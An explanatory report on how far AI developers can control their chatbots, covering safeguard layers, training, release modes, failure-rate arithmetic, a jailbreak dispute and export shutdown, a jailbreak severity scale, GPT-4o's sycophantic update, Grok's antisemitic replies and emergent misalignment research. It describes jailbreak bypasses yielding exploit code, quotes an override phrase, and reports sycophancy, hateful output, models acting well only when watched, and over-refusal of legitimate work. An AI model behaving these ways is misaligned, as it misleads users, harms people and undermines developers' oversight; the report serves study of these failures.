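# Whether AI developers can reliably control their chatbots, and how control differs for systems that provide information

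## How a chatbot is made and where its developer can intervene

A chatbot is a product in which a large language model answers a user's messages. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. The best-known chatbots include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

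Developers want their chatbots to answer most requests but decline some, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They work towards this through the text the model first learns from, the training that follows, the software around the model, and the terms for getting an account.

The model is one part of the chatbot. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Two products can also be built on one model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September, the company released its newest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used harmlessly or harmfully. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. For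 the November versions, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, available to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers.

### One message, from account to log

Suppose a small firm's network administrator reads about a new flaw in her mail server and asks a chatbot how an outsider could exploit it. She needs the answer to decide how urgent the repair is, but an intruder could send the same message. Companies do not publish their full arrangements, and the order of the parts varies, but a typical path is as follows.

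When a message arrives, the service checks what the sender's account may do. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement about its GPT-6 Astra model, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes tighter limits for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. For firms that connect their own software to a model, access can depend on the organisation, the project or the individual key, a long password that identifies the software. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, lists six tiers at OpenAI, from a free one to one that requires $1,000 in payments. Because these tiers are based on spending, OpenAI cannot use them to tell what a customer intends.

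Next, the company's software places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the administrator's message. They may set the tone, describe the product or confine the chatbot to one subject, and the user normally does not see them. If another firm built the product, that firm adds its own instructions. OpenAI ranks system and developer instructions above the user's, so a user who types "ignore your instructions" should not be able to override them.

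The message then goes to a classifier, a separate model that judges a request or an answer and can block it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several ways to build one. Developers can ask a language model a plain question ("Does the text contain harmful content?"), which is easy to set up but slow and costly at scale. They can train a dedicated model on examples of permitted and forbidden content. Or they can use a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations and costs little to run.

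A developer can send a flagged message to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model and the building of cutting-edge AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the product could refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user. The administrator might therefore get an answer from a weaker model than the one she chose.

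If nothing stops the message, the model receives the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the question as one text, and writes its answer one fragment at a time. OpenAI's reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. The model may also refuse to answer because of its training, which can happen even if the company has switched off every classifier.

Another classifier can check the answer while the model is still producing it and stop it partway. The company then stores the exchange for a time. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of equal or greater capability. Stored records can help expose an attacker who divides a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, or spreads it over several accounts, so that no single message looks wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that logs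 can reveal patterns the classifiers missed, but that keeping them reduces privacy. Once a pattern appears, the company can have an employee review the material, close the account or, in severe cases, notify the police.

Two kinds of error can occur along this path. A jailbreak is input that gets a chatbot to provide what its safeguards are meant to withhold, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Over-refusal occurs when safeguards block legitimate requests, and it is likely to affect the administrator. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

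Test results also depend on which parts of the chatbot are tested. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in production, so the whole chatbot might still block an answer that the model gave in the test. When a test does cover the whole chatbot, a good score does not show that the model would be safe without the classifiers.

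### How the model came to answer as it does

Developers train the model in two stages. The first is pre-training, in which they collect and clean text from across the internet and feed it to a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. For each stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that did come next more probable. This process runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

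The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may answer it or add similar questions, because both continuations occur in its training text. It has also learned chemistry, law and programming from that text, and it has no consistent tendency to refuse anything.

Post-training makes the base model usable in a chatbot. Developers first write or collect example answers, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. They then have the model's own answers rated. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer turns these preferences into a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. A second model can rate the answers instead of people, using a written set of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional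 AI. For mathematics and computer code, the reward can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Developers usually combine these methods and alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

A language model learns its behaviour in training, so it has no line of code that makes it reject a particular request. In ordinary software, an engineer would write that instruction and could later find and change it. Developers do have written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the principles behind Constitutional AI, but the model is trained on examples and ratings based on those rules. Its weights retain whatever pattern made the examples likely and the rewards high. That pattern may match the rules closely in the cases that came up in training, and the developer has to test how far the match extends.

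The priority of the system prompt, for example, is a tendency that the model has learned. OpenAI measures it with automated attacks in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. GPT-6 Astra followed the ranking in 99.99% of these tests, but that rate covers only the attacks that OpenAI tried. If the developer finds a failure, it can train the model on more examples and test it again, including for answers that the new training changed by accident. It can also leave the model unchanged and add safeguards around it.

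### Four kinds of intervention

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the available measures into groups. Four concern the chatbot itself, and a fifth covers help for defenders elsewhere in society, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Limiting capability means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or removing it later. For example, developers can remove documents about weapons development from the text before pre-training. This runs into the dual-use problem, because the papers that would help someone alter a pathogen also help others develop vaccines. The model may also assemble a dangerous answer from harmless information, and a user can supply the missing material in a message. Developers have also tried to make finished models "unlearn" a subject, but modest further training can bring the knowledge back.

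Shaping a model's behaviour changes what it does with its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. For example, the developer might train the model on conversations in which someone asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses. The Forum itself says the weakness is that current safety training changes surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities.

Developers can detect problems and intervene while the chatbot is in use. For example, a classifier can cut off an answer halfway, or an employee can review a flagged conversation. Together with refusal training, these measures are called post-training safeguards, meaning protections that the developer adds once the general model exists.

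Access controls determine who may use the system and which functions they get. For instance, a developer could give only verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely. The Forum also counts limits on what the model itself can reach as access controls. One example is a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which the model cannot access outside systems.

Developers seldom rely on one group of measures alone. To limit cyber misuse of Astra, OpenAI combined refusal training, classifiers and later action against abusers, and initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges such measures by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release.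 The layers are not fully independent. For example, someone who obtains a model's weights escapes the classifiers, the logs and the account check all at once.

### What the developer can still change after release

How much of this the developer still controls depends on how the model is released. A consumer app is the finished chatbot, on a website or a phone. A programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send messages to the model, so a shop, for example, can build a customer-service assistant on it. In both cases, the developer or a partner operates the computers that run the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run.

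| After release | Consumer app | Programming interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standing instructions | The developer | Largely the customer firm | Whoever runs the copy |
| Can the developer alter the classifiers? | Yes | Yes, for those it operates | No |
| Can the developer correct the model? | Yes, for all users | Yes, though customers' software may depend on the old version | Only by publishing a new version, which nobody has to adopt |
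| Can the developer shut out a user? | Yes, by closing the account | Yes, by revoking the key | No |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer can change a hosted system within days, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic announced at launch that it would weaken answers to a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. It reversed this within 48 hours of a hostile reaction, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and revised the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead. On 12 June, three days after the launch, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped following a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Such an order works only because the company still holds the model.

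The developer has less control over the model's surroundings when customers use it through the interface. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task that Astra is carrying out, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the interface stops. OpenAI had earlier delayed interface access to GPT-5.5, saying that "API deployments require different safeguards" (quoted in Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5 Safety & Security*). Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, and suggests that developers screen the customers and the data.

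A developer that publishes its model's weights has no such checkpoint. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters. Companies may run it themselves but need a separate commercial licence to sell access to others, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. Mistral can take legal action against a firm that breaks the licence terms, but it has no technical means of stopping the firm. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other machines. Safeguards built into the weights survive publication best. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before training can be ten times more effective against later harmful retraining than defences that developers add after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities.

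Most of the newest leading models are not open in this way; all eight in TecAdmin's list for November 2026 are available only through services run by their developers or partners. Developers may still struggle to control models that they keep in their possession. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never be released to the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company has announced a general halt to releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

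What would a developer have to show before its control of a chatbot could be called reliable? Do refusal training, classifiers and monitoring provide that control today, both for systems that only supply information and for those that take actions? Where they don't, does limiting who may use a system, and for what, work better?

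## What reliable control would mean

A developer has reliable control of a chatbot if it can keep the chatbot's behaviour within stated limits, failing no more often than a stated rate, for the people who will use it and the conditions they will use it in. The developer needs to put the limits and the rate on record before release. Otherwise it can decide after each incident that the behaviour was acceptable, or that the failure was too rare to matter.

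To control a system in this sense, a developer must be able to specify how it should behave, predict what it will do, keep it within its limits, and correct or withdraw it when it exceeds them. In the earlier example, a network administrator asked a chatbot how an outsider could exploit her mail server. The developer first has to specify how the chatbot should answer. Perhaps it should explain how serious the flaw is and how to repair it, but not write a working attack. The developer also needs to know before release how the chatbot will respond to her question, including when someone asks it in another language or at the end of a long conversation. The chatbot must still withhold the attack when a user insists. If it provides the attack anyway, the developer should be able to find out, fix the fault and, if the fix takes time, switch the chatbot off.

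A developer can have some of these abilities without the others. A company that publishes its model's weights may have carefully specified and tested the model's behaviour, but it cannot withdraw the copies. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "exploit" is easy to predict, but it enforces a poor specification because it blocks administrators as well as intruders.

### Control, values, helpfulness and accuracy

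A model with good values would avoid harming people even where its developer had written no rule. But it might also reject a legitimate instruction that it judged to be wrong, and its developer would then lack control of it. An obedient model could be fully under the control of a developer with bad aims. Evidence that a model's limits hold therefore doesn't show that they are good limits.

Control is separate from helpfulness, which is how well a chatbot does what its users want. A chatbot that gives an intruder a clear, working attack is very helpful to the intruder, but its developer has failed to control it. Control is also separate from accuracy. The chatbot could stay within every limit and still tell the administrator that her version of the software is safe when it is not. A developer may set a limit on factual errors, and wrong answers above that limit would then count as failures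 of control, but most of the limits in this section concern what a chatbot should withhold.

### Failure in ordinary use and under attack

A chatbot's failure rate depends heavily on who is using it. In ordinary use, a sample of a few thousand conversations gives a fair estimate of the share that stays within the developer's limits. Rare failures that nobody is trying to cause are harder to measure, because they arise when an unusual user, subject or turn of conversation creates a situation the tests didn't cover. Reliability against someone trying to defeat the safeguards is a separate matter, because that person deliberately looks for failures.

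Even very rare failures add up at the scale of the leading products. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 1.2 billion conversations a week with a chatbot and that it breaks its limits once in a million conversations. It then fails 1,200 times a week, or about 62,000 times a year. Someone who held twenty conversations a week would wait nearly a thousand years, on average, to see a failure, so almost no users would ever see one. To bring the expected number below one a week, the developer would need a failure rate below one in 1.2 billion conversations.

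Testing can hardly confirm failure rates this low. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that *n* independent test conversations show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer has to run about three million test conversations without a failure. The test conversations must also resemble real ones, including the strange ones that the developer has the most trouble imagining.

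A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 may only delay a patient attacker, who can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% after three hundred.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt, so 63% may be too low. If the attacker then publishes what worked, other people can succeed on the first try. But the figure may also be too high, because a safeguard may block every variation of one approach for the same reason, leaving the hundredth with little more chance than the first. The developer may also notice the attempts in its logs and close the account before one succeeds. The hours, skill and money that a successful attack takes may therefore be a better measure of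 a chatbot's resistance than a percentage.

Figures from attacks and from ordinary use are not interchangeable. OpenAI's 99.99% figure for Astra, for example, came from automated attacks, so multiplying the remaining 0.01% by the number of ordinary conversations would give a large but meaningless number of failures.

None of these rates measure over-refusal, which is when a chatbot refuses legitimate requests. A chatbot that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. A developer that claims reliable control therefore has to state how many legitimate requests it will accept blocking and how many harmful answers it will accept letting through.

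### An early warning

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that leading companies did not know how to control their AI systems. He began with an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a story-writing model to leave out violence, however strongly the prompt suggested it. By Alexander's account, Redwood had to find and correct 6,000 wrong responses to halve the failure rate, and skilled users could still get round the training. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, and that it might never reach zero.

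If Alexander's guess is right, ten halvings would cut the failure rate about a thousandfold and take 60,000 corrected responses, which a large company could afford. But each halving also makes the remaining failures twice as hard to find, so the tenth batch of 6,000 would take about 500 times as much searching as the first. Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public partly to get this searching done for free. Redwood's figure comes from one early model and one kind of limit, so it is not a basis for estimating the work a present-day chatbot would need.

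He also pointed to a fault in the specification itself. As he reconstructed it, the people who rated ChatGPT's answers wanted them to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims conflict. When ChatGPT lacked the information to answer a question, it made up an answer that sounded helpful. When asked whether men are taller than women on average, it gave a false answer rather than one that might offend. Correcting one of these errors could make another more likely.

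Alexander expected OpenAI to bring ChatGPT close to the usual level of computer security, where spy agencies and "a few obsessives" can break a product and everyone else uses it as intended. He worried more about later systems, arguing that this approach would collapse once a single failure could be disastrous, or once a model learned to behave well only while someone was watching. In June 2026 the US government acted as though one chatbot might already have reached the point where even a single failure was unacceptable.

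### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The public version therefore depended on its safeguards, while a few partners in a defensive programme called Glasswing received the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the company, the US and UK governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak.

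Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower bypass. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding on a call about another subject with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the models off the market.

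The two sides disagree about what happened that day. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. White House officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

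Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls by letter. Anthropic now needed the government's approval before any foreign national could use them, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

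Technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington for talks, and according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. It is unclear how literally the officials meant this. Sacks wrote that the problem should be easy to resolve. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. If so, the government wanted time to prepare and did not need the guardrails to be perfect.

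In response to the stricter demand, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect them quickly. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, all the leading developers would have to stop releasing new models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible by demanding unhackable* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that other available models could also find software flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of good tools.

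The government still had reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and Amazon, a partner with no obvious motive to harm the company, had found a way past them. An official who learns of a narrow bypass cannot quickly tell whether it is part of a broader one. If it is, waiting could do more harm than a few weeks without the product. A senior White House official also said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to the website We Got This Covered, which drew on reporting by Politico. Officials were also angry that Anthropic had launched before the government had set up the office that would review such releases, although a recent executive order had made that review voluntary.

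Anthropic's best counterevidence came later, when it tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get easily. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its business depended on the claim being tested, although the open letter supported the same conclusion.

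Much of the information an outsider would need to settle the dispute never became public. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions, and its report appears to have stayed private. Unnamed sources told reporters that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

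The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier which, it said, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said the remaining answers might contain some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, and the announcement does not include the number or kind of tests behind it. If about 1% of attempts succeed, as in the arithmetic above, an attacker who faced no other defences and whose attempts were independent would need about a hundred tries on average to get one of these answers. Anthropic's case therefore depends on those answers being harmless and on its being able to detect from its logs anyone who tries that many times.

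Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing unit, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the export order had treated as inadequate.

The episode shows how the four abilities differ. Anthropic could withdraw the product within hours, but only for everyone at once. It could correct a known fault in about two weeks. It had not predicted this particular bypass, despite all the testing before launch. On specification, the parties could not agree whether Fable 5 had broken its limits.

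### What the limits were

Anthropic had faced that last difficulty in the first days after launch. A well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have freed Fable 5 from its restrictions and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company counted a jailbreak as real only if it defeated the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, not if it merely talked the model out of a refusal. The distinction is reasonable, but a developer that draws it after someone has claimed a jailbreak invites suspicion.

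After the relaunch, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. They should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a system to test its security, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking, even though such work is routine for professionals. The classifiers allow some low-risk dual-use work, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. They should allow benign work, such as debugging or installing security updates. The administrator could therefore ask about the history of a flaw, but she would probably get no working exploit, even to test a server she runs.

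Anthropic sets the classifier to start blocking before the point where it thinks harm begins, so the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should reach only material from this band. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, reached only the margin or the ambiguous requests next to it.

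The published list does not entirely fit that defence. In it, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet Amazon's researchers obtained code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic may well be right that the code was harmless, since much weaker models could write it. But Fable 5 still seems to have done something prohibited by the limits Anthropic later wrote down.

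A wide margin also blocks many legitimate requests, because most people who ask about security are not criminals. Suppose that one request in a thousand is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 malicious ones and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in June interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change in the other direction, after which the biology classifier blocks far fewer benign requests than it did at launch. A developer can adjust the margin, but blocking fewer legitimate requests means letting more malicious ones through, and vice versa.

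### Grading jailbreaks by severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of Amazon's finding. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

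The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools the attacker already has.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find and that they keep confidential gets zero.

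The assessor adds up the scores to place the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The assessor may raise the final band but not lower it. For instance, the assessor may raise it because the chatbot has revealed a single previously unknown flaw in very widely used software. SecurityBrief UK reports that the published examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

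A jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do at the time, even if the model's output is the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a great deal and scored high. If a model found the same flaw today, the jailbreak would score CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

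This moving baseline makes sense for a single decision, because blocking what any free scanner can do protects nobody and hinders people like the administrator. Over several years, though, the baseline could hide a growing danger. If each company compares its jailbreaks with what its competitors' models already provide, every new model may add only a little, while the help available to attackers keeps increasing. Low discoverability is also less reassuring than the draft suggests, since an attacker may independently find what a researcher has kept secret. And if developers grade the jailbreaks of their own products, they will have a reason to be lenient.

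The scale would at least have narrowed the argument over Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding involved no capability gain and belongs in CJS-0. An official who disagreed would have had to name something Fable 5 did that weaker models could not, and a government laboratory could have checked the claim.

### Zero failures, a failure rate or weighted failures

A standard of zero failures is easy to state, and it suits cases in which one failure could kill many people. But no amount of testing can show that a chatbot meets it, because the next attempt might work. A developer could meet it only by removing the dangerous capability or withholding the product. Anthropic treated that consequence as proof that the standard was unreasonable. It probably is unreasonable for a narrow bypass that reveals minor flaws. But if a chatbot could give a small group the means to cause a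 catastrophe, it might be right to keep it off the market, even if every competitor's product had to be kept off too.

People can measure a failure rate, compare it between products and track it over time. It works well for average use but poorly against attackers, because the rate then depends on their skill and patience. It also counts a rude remark and a working cyberattack equally.

Weighting failures by severity corrects this. The expected number of failures of each kind is multiplied by the harm each one does, and the results are added up. If a chatbot produces 1,200 trivial failures a week, each causing 1 unit of harm, and one grave failure every ten years, causing 10 million units, the trivial failures contribute 1,200 units a week to the total and the grave one about 19,000. Halving the trivial failures would make the chatbot look twice as reliable by failure count but would reduce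 the expected harm by only about 3%. The weakness of the method is that the gravest failures dominate the total, and developers have the least evidence about how often these occur and how much harm they do.

Reliable control requires a separate acceptable failure rate for each level of severity. A developer might tolerate many minor failures, accept a few moderate ones if it repairs them quickly, and commit to withdrawing the product if it finds a critical one that it cannot promptly fix. It would also state how many legitimate requests it expects to block to meet those limits. Anthropic's draft defines the severity levels, and the company has promised to begin countermeasures immediately when it confirms a jailbreak at the most severe level. But the draft does not specify how many jailbreaks at each level a model may have and still stay on the market. Anthropic and the government could therefore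 agree on the severity of the next jailbreak and still disagree about whether to switch the model off.

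## Why training does not fix behaviour exactly

A developer that has set limits and acceptable failure rates still needs a model that keeps to them. It relies mainly on post-training, which usually brings the model's behaviour close to what the developer wanted. Attackers cause many of the failures, but in 2025 two leading chatbots misbehaved with ordinary users after routine changes by their own developers.

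### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used by many ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the rewards used in training.

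In reinforcement learning, OpenAI calculates the reward as a weighted total of several measures, called reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

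Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody asked for flattery. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

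Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the update because the other results were good. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and users who like flattery will reward it in a trial as well as in training.

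The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release. The rollback removed the fault by discarding the update, so OpenAI did not need to know exactly which change had caused it. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

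### Grok and its instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Its two best-known failures in 2025 both began with a change to its system prompt, and xAI did not blame new training for either. Training still matters because a model learns from examples how to respond to instructions, so someone who writes a new instruction has to test it to find out everything it does.

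Early on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one user who asked about a picture of a dog received a long reply about the killing of white farmers. The next day, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts had also affected Grok's answers on that subject. xAI did not confirm this, and the published version of the instruction came from Grok itself, which is a weak source.

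xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the earlier prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, public system prompts and a monitoring team on duty around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading it, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI, quoted by Engadget, said that an update late on 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use. The company ran experiments to find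 which lines were responsible and settled on three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a human employee given the same instructions would be unlikely to read them as permission for Nazi propaganda. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

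xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, but NPR linked the behaviour to a different one, which xAI had added at the weekend and removed on the Tuesday. That instruction was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The programmer Simon Willison also found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Legislators asked xAI what tests it ran before an update and whether any of them covered antisemitism (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

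New faults soon appeared in Grok 4, the next version. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked what it thought about a subject, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and followed that. xAI adjusted the prompt again to address both problems, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces.

### Narrow training with broad effects

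A developer can read a system prompt and restore the old one, but the effects of further training are harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to harm people, although the training set contained nothing of the kind.

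About 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, the researchers' term for malicious answers of this sort. But the researchers had picked those questions after seeing interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had chosen in advance. The lower figure is a fairer measure of how far the change spread.

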